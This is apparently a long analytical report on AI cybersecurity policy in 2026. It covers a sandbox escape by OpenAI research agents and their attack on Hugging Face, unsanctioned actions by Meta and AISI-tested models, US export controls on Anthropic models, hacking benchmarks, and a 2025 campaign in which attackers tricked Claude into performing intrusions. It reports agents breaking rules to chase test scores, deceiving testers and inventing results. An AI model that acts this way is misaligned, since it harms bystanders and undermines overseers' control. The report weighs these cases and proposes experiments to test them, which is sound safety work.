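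Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with allowing an inquiry at all, but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They quote Greenblatt, who said the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on its last visit, when OpenAI provided much fuller data. The team had formed a different picture from four days' work with partial data, so its account of the agents' motives might change again if it had access to May's training records. The basic course of events is more certain, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently.

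### Meta, the AI Security Institute and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. According to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, Irregular was running the test and had mistakenly left the model with internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in an outside service. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems.

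Irregular said the incident did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Meta's model had no barrier to break through, so the case is little evidence of whether it could have escaped a properly closed sandbox. It does show that a model can attack a bystander when a tester makes an ordinary mistake. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company isolates and detects such behaviour, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

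The problem extends beyond OpenAI's unusually persistent research model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident with agents it had deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. The institute traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody is thought to have come to harm.

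In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A better sandbox could not have solved this, because customers would have connected the model to their own files, accounts and networks.

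### Misaligned models or careless operators

Many safety researchers see the July attack as a clear case of misalignment. The models pursued a test score by means that nobody at OpenAI wanted, and often recognised this in their reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

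Woodward and Rogoyski instead blame people at OpenAI, who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment properly. They write that the models "did what they had been instructed to do", which was to find complicated ways through a computer system, and that the operators had not reliably enforced any boundaries. In their view, calling the models "rogue" attributes a human failure to the models' intentions.

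The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, that OpenAI's announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the tone, but Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier, so OpenAI didn't choose when the story began, and the delays to its research were expensive.

The warnings are the strongest support for the containment argument. OpenAI staff had seen forbidden internet access in May. On 5 July they found that agents had broken into an internal service, and the company restarted the tests two days later. Calling this a management failure doesn't require a theory of the agents' motives.

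The claim that the models did as they were told is weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski based their account on July's disclosures and news coverage. The later investigation found that agents had been told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used another method. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe a system with no representation of what its operator wants, but many agents wrote down what the operator wanted and then did something else. The agent that tried to break into an internal service on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and nobody had asked it to break into anything.

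Woodward and Rogoyski are right that the boundaries were poorly enforced, but the agents could also have been misaligned. A gap in the isolation gave the agents an opportunity, and their habits determined what they did with it. In its own reports, OpenAI blames both the weak isolation and the agents' habits. Calling the model misaligned doesn't excuse the company, which trained it to be persistent and rewarded it for cheating. The developer is responsible whether the failure lies more with the people who train models or with the people who secure them.

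### Where the two views lead to different policies

If containment was the main problem, OpenAI could safely keep using the research model in a better sandbox. Governments would set standards for test environments, and investigators would examine network settings and who approved the restart. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems, and that rules about public release don't cover a model its developer hasn't released.

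If misalignment was the main problem, the model itself needs to change, because it will use the next security gap too. Developers would test how a model behaves under pressure before giving it much access, even internally, and hold it back if it did badly. Investigators would need the training records. OpenAI has strengthened its sandboxes and is also training models to stop and report when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

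A company with limited staff still has to decide whether to improve isolation first. That is usually the quicker option, and isolation works whatever the model's motives are. But it becomes less reliable as models get better at hacking, and it protects less once customers give an agent their passwords and an internet connection. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

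The risk also grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure) and shares what it finds. With 20,000 agents running, the chance that at least one gets out is about 86%. If better training makes each agent a hundred times less likely to get out, the chance falls to 2%. But if the developer runs two million agents, it rises back to 86%. Training that makes misbehaviour rare therefore can't replace isolation and monitoring when a company runs agents on a huge scale.

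### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would be to tell the models plainly never to touch systems outside the exercise, whatever happens to their score, and see whether they obey. The July instructions were a poor test of this because they presented the rule as a condition for passing, and the agents treated it as something checked by a scorer they might fool. AISI's agents had no such instruction either, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

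In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from one of the company's commercial products. The instructions tell the model to stay within bounds. This favours the containment view, because it suggests that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the trouble. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions did by themselves.

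Testers could separate the effects of the instructions and the software by running the same tasks with neither, with each alone, and with both. The sandbox would need a realistic way out, leading to a harmless copy of the internet. If a clear instruction alone stopped nearly all the intrusions, poor instructions would be the better explanation for what happened in July. If agents kept breaking in after acknowledging the rule, it would be hard to call that anything but misalignment.

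The tests would also need many runs. If AISI repeated its 122 runs with an explicit prohibition and saw no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, or 500 agents out of 20,000. A model might also behave well because it has recognised that it is in an experiment, so testers should check its reasoning for signs of this.

Researchers could vary the test in two ways. They could give agents ordinary office work, where nothing in the task suggests hacking, and count how often they attack the systems around them. The spreadsheet agent did this, but one case doesn't give a rate. They could also give agents stuck on an impossible task an easy way to say so and stop, with no loss of score. If most of them take it, the July agents were probably responding to a badly designed test. If they keep looking for a way to cheat, training has given them a habit that they will carry into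 other work.

Outsiders can't yet run any of this on the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI has locked away that model's weights and says its own researchers can't use it either. Outsiders would have to start with GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the attackers.

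## The case for state control of the most capable models

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves who may use their strongest models. Many people in national security think the state should decide. They regard a model that can break into well-protected systems as a strategic asset, and they want the government to see it first, use it, and keep it from rival powers.

### Why intelligence agencies want the models first

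US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on their most sensitive systems. Senator Mark Warner, relaying what National Security Agency (NSA) head Joshua Rudd had said, told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that the model had broken into almost all of the classified systems within hours (The Standard, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*). An unnamed official was more cautious, telling the Associated Press that Mythos had found some flaws within hours but that this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems*).

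The state has a good reason to get the most capable models first. If a model can find flaws in classified systems in an afternoon, the agencies that run those systems need to repair them before a rival has a similar model. Agencies may also know things a developer doesn't, such as which foreign intelligence service is trying to get into the power grid. And developers have commercial interests. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that two of the most powerful US technology companies were about to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has an obvious reason to keep its products on sale.

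The CIA's director wants the state to use the models as well as inspect them. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, called their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons" and said the CIA must master AI better than its adversaries do. The agency had raised the status of its cyber intelligence centre, which Ratcliffe called its sword, and set up a separate directorate as its shield. It was also trying to buy most new technology within six months, a process that had often taken three years.

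The nuclear comparison conveys the stakes but is a poor guide to policy. Unlike a warhead, a hacking model can help repair a water company's network, so a state that restricts the model also takes a repair tool away from its friends. The state's offensive and defensive aims can conflict too. An agency that wants to use a software flaw against a rival has a reason to leave it unrepaired, even though hospitals in its own country may use software with the same flaw.

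Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls for "cyber overmatch", a lead in both attack and defence that would let American defenders move faster than their attackers. The firm had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network on their own, and scored them from the network's logs. Seventeen got in, and four gained full control of the domain, the system that manages a network's users and machines. But the firm judged that only one model could carry out every stage of an attack.

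Booz Allen sells cyber and AI services to the US government, so it would profit from the build-up it recommends. Its results are a good reason to strengthen defences quickly, but a weaker reason to keep one American model from foreigners, because nearly all the models, including Chinese ones, could already break into the network.

### Eighteen days in June

The US government tried this kind of control in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

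At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

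Officials had heard, reportedly from Amazon, about a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

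Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. They also had reason to wonder about the motive, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government was singling out the company. Despite the designation, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had been using Mythos Preview.

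A few early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation but could not get access. South Korea's government and companies had to stop taking part in Project Glasswing, as The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

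On 22 June the Five Eyes partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced AI might overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, 2026). Ten days earlier, one of these countries had cut off the others' access to the models that caused the most concern.

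On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reported that US officials had earlier worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecoms company. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to approved partners at the government's request. About 20 organisations got the strongest version, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, and OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

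The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) described the result as a licensing regime that officials denied having, with rules they seemed to make up as they went along.

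### Controlling access to a running model

The Commerce Department has often used "is-informed" letters like this one to stop sales of advanced chips to particular Chinese customers. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. Until June 2026 the department had never used one to control access to an AI model. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 covering model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

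Weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law because they are a specific thing that someone can send abroad. But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

The government could also try to control a model's answers. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain restricted goods, including some hacking tools, so a dangerous answer to a foreign user might count as an export. This would be a reason to block such answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

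The June letter went further and treated use of the model as an export in itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this surprised lawyers. The department's export bureau had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it didn't already have it.

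The letter relied partly on a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for fearing they could help those services, but they know of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

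The legal difficulty is partly practical. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that export law deals with separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. An official can inspect a crate of chips and ask where it is going, but a hosted model may answer millions of requests a day. Whether a request is dangerous depends on what it asks for and who is making it, and a licence for the whole model cannot account for those differences.

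### What allied countries lost

Supporters of state control want attackers to lose access and friendly defenders to keep it, but the June order cut off both. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the reported bypass and thought it consisted of questions that ordinary defenders would ask. The researcher called the order an "own goal" for national defence.

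Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart, so a supporter of the order could blame the company for the worldwide shutdown. Better identity checks would have spared American users, but they would not have helped a British hospital or a Korean telecoms company, because the letter covered all foreign nationals, with no exception for allies.

Woodward and Rogoyski extend their argument to what they call dependent states, meaning nearly every country except the United States and China. Those two control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Other countries rent access, and the June order showed that a foreign government could end that access within hours. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access too, because the order applied to the supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an analysis by the Peterson Institute for International Economics,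 which argued that improvised American controls could help China. The analysis also reported a warning from France's president, Emmanuel Macron, that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight.

Buyers who fear a cut-off have a reason to choose another supplier. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* adds that strict controls deprive US companies of the sales that pay for their next products. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, said European and Asian customers were already looking elsewhere, including to Chinese open-weight models. But two and a half weeks without a product seems too short to change many large contracts. Figures on how many customers switched would be better evidence than reports of customers' anger.

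Most countries cannot build a rival to the leading models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. As a cheaper route to independence, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a government store the weights of a good open-weight model and keep enough computers of its own to run it. They put the cost at tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. The computers matter as much as the weights, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3.

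That fallback also depends partly on US policy. Reports in July said the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. An association writing for 179 company founders and member companies objected, as did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. In June, a presidential memorandum directed US national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski note that they advise other countries to do the same.

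### Replies from the national-security side

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans were wrong to see the order as a "kill switch" aimed at them. It may have been a response to a real security problem, even if a clumsy or excessive one. American users lost the models as well, which supports this reading. But a country planning its defences has to worry about what another government can do, whatever that government's motives were in this case.

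Many supporters of state control accept the criticism of the government's methods. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no trusted, standard way to judge a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies, so it resorts to emergency controls and private pressure. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect improvisation to work even worse against future risks. When Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass stressed how quickly the government had acted on its concerns.

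Published criteria would answer much of the objection, because every developer would know which models were controlled. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the export bureau could identify the technical characteristics that worry it and add them to an existing temporary category of the control list. But such a list would become outdated, as a company's capability threshold does, because models pass it within months and defences change too.

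Allies could also negotiate guaranteed access. Chatham House reports attempts to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 summit in June. Woodward and Rogoyski want binding promises of advance consultation and exceptions for allied defenders. Events in September show why allies might want these commitments in writing. More than two months after the June order had ended, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute its new Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, although similar US organisations got it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA still had no access to the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

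### Encryption and satellite navigation

In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, hoping to keep adversaries from hiding their messages. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and companies lobbied against the rules. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading either.

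The comparison with encryption software holds for open-weight models, which people can copy just as freely, but not for hosted models. Anyone with an encryption program could run it on an ordinary computer for years, whatever the government later decided, but Fable 5's users never had a copy. Building a replacement also takes far more than a published method, since training runs for the largest models may cost over $1 billion by 2027.

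A control on a hosted model can therefore work until someone else builds a comparable one. In this case that took about four months, from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

Satellite navigation is a better guide to how allies behave. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The Europeans built their own system, Galileo, even though they were American allies. China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

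But Galileo's engineers had a fairly steady target. Once their satellites worked, Europe had its own navigation for as long as it maintained them. A country that spent billions matching this year's best AI model would be behind again next year, because the cost of frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half annually. Most allies are therefore unlikely to build an AI version of Galileo. However, they can download a model that is only months behind the best, an option GPS users lacked.

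The US government runs GPS, but private companies own the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes promises of continued access even harder to believe, because the companies answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But the companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and will resist losing it. Anthropic spent two weeks in daily talks to get its models back, whereas the military had no similar commercial reason to restore the full GPS signal.

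### China's request and its draft controls

China has tried to get the American models and is preparing controls of its own. At a conference in Singapore in April 2026, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. US officials told The New York Times they were almost certain that Beijing had approved the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it didn't know of the request and denied that the Chinese government was involved.

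Anthropic refused without an order from Washington, so the case for legal control depends on less open attempts to gain access. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 did so through ordinary commercial accounts. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*, the new controls were introduced partly because US officials suspected that Chinese organisations might use American models to attack critical infrastructure.

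On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

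The draft is nearly the reverse of the June order. The Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using a model on American servers, while the Chinese ministry would regulate exports of the technology but not restrict remote use. This would be easier on foreign customers for now, but it would also give Beijing more say over future open-weight releases, which many countries regard as insurance against American restrictions.

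Woodward and Rogoyski had warned before the draft appeared that Beijing might change its policy if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A government that has already stored a model's weights would keep that model but might not get the next one.

### Whether the controls slow attackers more than defenders

A rule based on nationality works best against people who report their nationality truthfully. An honest defender at a Korean company stops work when the order arrives, but a spy can evade it with a false identity, a stolen account or an American front company. Developers could check how serious this problem is by reviewing the accounts they have closed for hacking and counting how many a nationality rule would have blocked.

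June offers little evidence. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so attackers had hardly begun to use it, and American institutions had Mythos 5 to themselves for only four days. If only Americans had the newest model for several months, researchers could compare how quickly American and European software makers repair serious flaws. Intelligence agencies could also check whether the hacking groups they follow become less capable after a cut-off or switch to another model within days.

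The earlier, invented example of a delayed release can be extended to include allies. In that example, the chosen partners repaired 500 of the 10,000 flaws each month, all defenders together could repair 750 a month, and attackers got a similar model after five months. If no attackers got access early, restricting the model saved about 29,200 flaw-months of exposure compared with releasing it immediately.

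Suppose that foreign organisations do two-fifths of the partners' repairs and the government excludes them. The remaining partners repair 300 flaws a month, so an average of 9,250 are open during the five months. Even if the exclusion keeps out every attacker, the saving falls to:

5 × 9,250 × (300 ÷ 750) = 18,500 flaw-months.

Excluding the allies is worthwhile only if attackers with at least 24% of the world's attacking capacity would otherwise get the model. If leaks and false accounts would have given it to attackers with only 10%, exclusion does more harm than good, however well the government enforces it.

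People in national security might reply that 24% is not so high, since a single foreign intelligence service could do more damage than thousands of criminals. This argument would be fair if they could show that such a service was using the model, or was about to, and that excluding allied defenders would stop it. The evidence might be secret, but legislators or allied agencies with security clearances could examine it. The calculation also leaves out any advantage the United States gains by using the model against its rivals, an advantage its allies may not share.

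## How much AI adds to real attacks

The four views of the danger differ partly because nobody knows how many successful attacks would not have happened without AI. If there are few, most of the money should go to ordinary security measures, but a large number would strengthen the case for withholding models or putting them under state control. The worry about misaligned models depends less on what criminals do, but it assumes that models can get through real defences.

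Evidence of how much AI adds to real attacks comes from tests, from developers' claims about their own models, and from attacks on real victims. Researchers control the conditions of a test, so they know what the model did, but those conditions may differ from the ones at a real company. Developers know their own models best, but they also have a financial interest in selling them. Attacks on real victims show harm, but investigators often can't tell which tools the attacker used.

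### A simulated company network

The best-known test is The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range that AISI used to compare Kimi K3 with closed models. The agent starts with access to one part of a simulated corporate network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details and move between machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, so an agent that gets stuck still gets credit for its progress. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

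In March 2026 the best public model completed just over half the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. The model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model had eighteen months earlier, according to the NCSC figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Public models did especially badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

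A month later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table gives the results since then, including those from Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI first used in the autumn.

| When AISI reported it | Model | Range | Complete intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
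| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The two strongest closed models | The Last Ones | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be luck, but luck can't explain the change from no model finishing in March to several finishing by July. According to AISI, the later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

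Some accounts say a person would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, but the better figure is about 20. AISI gave that figure in its July comparison, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also attributes it to the institute. If an expert charged £100 an hour (an invented rate), the job would cost £2,000, enough for about 30 of the £65 attempts. In March this cost comparison made the models look more useful than they were, because 30 half-finished intrusions are worth little to a thief. It became much more relevant once models could finish the job.

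The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no active defenders, no security software, and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts inside the network. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but The Decoder noted that the results could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

### A harder network with no planted flaw

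AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps to answer some of those objections, and the NCSC helped review the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, management and research systems in separate domains. Administrators have their own protected workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run security software. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted flaws.

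The agents had a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months building the range, and models solved it the first time it was used.

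Twelve successes in twelve runs make it likely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about three-quarters. How far the result applies to other networks is much less certain:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- One of the built-in Windows protections was off, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines.
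- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration mistake gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems.

Some of these made the attack easier, but a small network with no forgotten systems may be harder to break into than a real company's. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better set-up, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

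Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reaches a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. It reports a 100% average success rate on both its network attack and its vulnerability exercises, and concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the model did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and it scored only 52% on avoiding detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. AISI and Irregular probably mean different things by "hardened", so both results can be right. The detection score deserves more attention than it has had, because the Zero Energy intrusions took hours, and a competent security team at a real company might have stopped some of them in that time. AISI could test this by putting such a team on the range.

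AISI's ranges measure autonomy but not uplift, because AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

### What Anthropic said Mythos could do

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement alarmed governments and banks and drew criticism. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers under pressure to raise money have mixed news of small improvements with announcements that might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", including warnings that their own models are dangerous.

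One independent researcher complained that nobody outside Anthropic had verified the numbers, and found several qualifications in Anthropic's own report. Mythos achieved full code execution in 72.4% of cases in a test based on the Firefox browser, but the target was an imitation of Firefox without some of its protections, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found the bugs. Anthropic also wrote that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs". Without those two bugs, Mythos's success rate fell below 5%, and the researcher pointed out that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better.

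Anthropic's report supports the criticism of this test. The 72.4% mostly measures how reliably Mythos could exploit two particular flaws, and it would badly mislead a reader who took it for the success rate against a typical Firefox bug. But there were too few successes on the remaining bugs for the comparison with Sonnet to show much about which model was better. The test also provides no evidence for the larger claim that Mythos could find flaws, because it started with flaws that another model had found.

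The claim about finding vulnerabilities has better support. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla had to write the patches, so it had good reason to reject false alarms. Microsoft's engineers found more bugs in SharePoint than they could fix. In May, staff at Calif.io used Mythos to create an exploit that worked on computers with Apple's M5 chip, which suggests that the model also helped skilled people write exploits.

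Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, but that total is probably too high. Patrick Garrity says Mythos rated about 90% of the flaws it found as high severity, while the people who maintain the software put the share closer to 60%. If the same ratio holds for all 10,000, about 6,700 would still count as serious, which is far more than defenders were able to repair.

Another group of testers gave eight open-source models a short piece of code containing one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight identified it. One was a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. This is a good reason not to assume that every headline discovery required Mythos. It is weaker evidence that small models can do Mythos's job, because searching an entire operating system for a flaw is much harder than recognising it in a short piece of code. A model that flagged all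 code as flawed would also pass the test. The testers could address both problems by giving the small models whole programs, some flawed and some already repaired, and counting false alarms as well as correct finds.

In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored sharply above the earlier trend, which counts against Meserole's argument that Mythos was on trend. But both models reached the limit of what those tests could measure, and Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. Neither set of tests can therefore show how large the jump was.

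Newer models have made much of the argument about exploit writing outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, where the best closed models in July had achieved full code execution on only about half the tasks. Whatever Mythos could do in April, models can now write exploits for a varied set of known browser flaws. It is still unclear how much of that ability reaches attackers.

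### The espionage campaign of 2025

The clearest account of an AI-run attack still predates Mythos. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive security testing.

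Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in the attack. It surveyed the targets, exploited flaws, collected login details, moved through networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. People stepped in at a few decision points. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported, largely autonomous attack at scale outside a laboratory.

The group succeeded against only a few of its targets. Claude also overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check them. The hacking tools were mostly open source and unsophisticated. Outside analysts thought what was new was how the group had organised the work and the number of targets.

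The 80–90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, which is different from its share of the harm. A team that hands over that much of its work could in principle attack five to ten times as many organisations with the same staff. In practice it would manage fewer, because checking for false results takes time. The figure comes from Anthropic, which could see what the group asked Claude to do but may have seen little of what its members did elsewhere. If they spent weeks choosing targets and building their system, their real share of the work was larger than the figure suggests.

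The campaign is good evidence that AI let a skilled group attempt more intrusions. Researchers can't judge from it whether AI also made each attempt more likely to work, because nobody has published how often the same group succeeded when people did the work by hand.

Claude's made-up results were an obstacle in 2025, but they may not be one now. On Zero Energy, the agents had to actually gain control of the systems, so made-up results would not have counted.

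### From the June warning to the autumn attacks

On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about risk could become outdated "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported. Events over the next five months give some idea of how accurate this forecast was.

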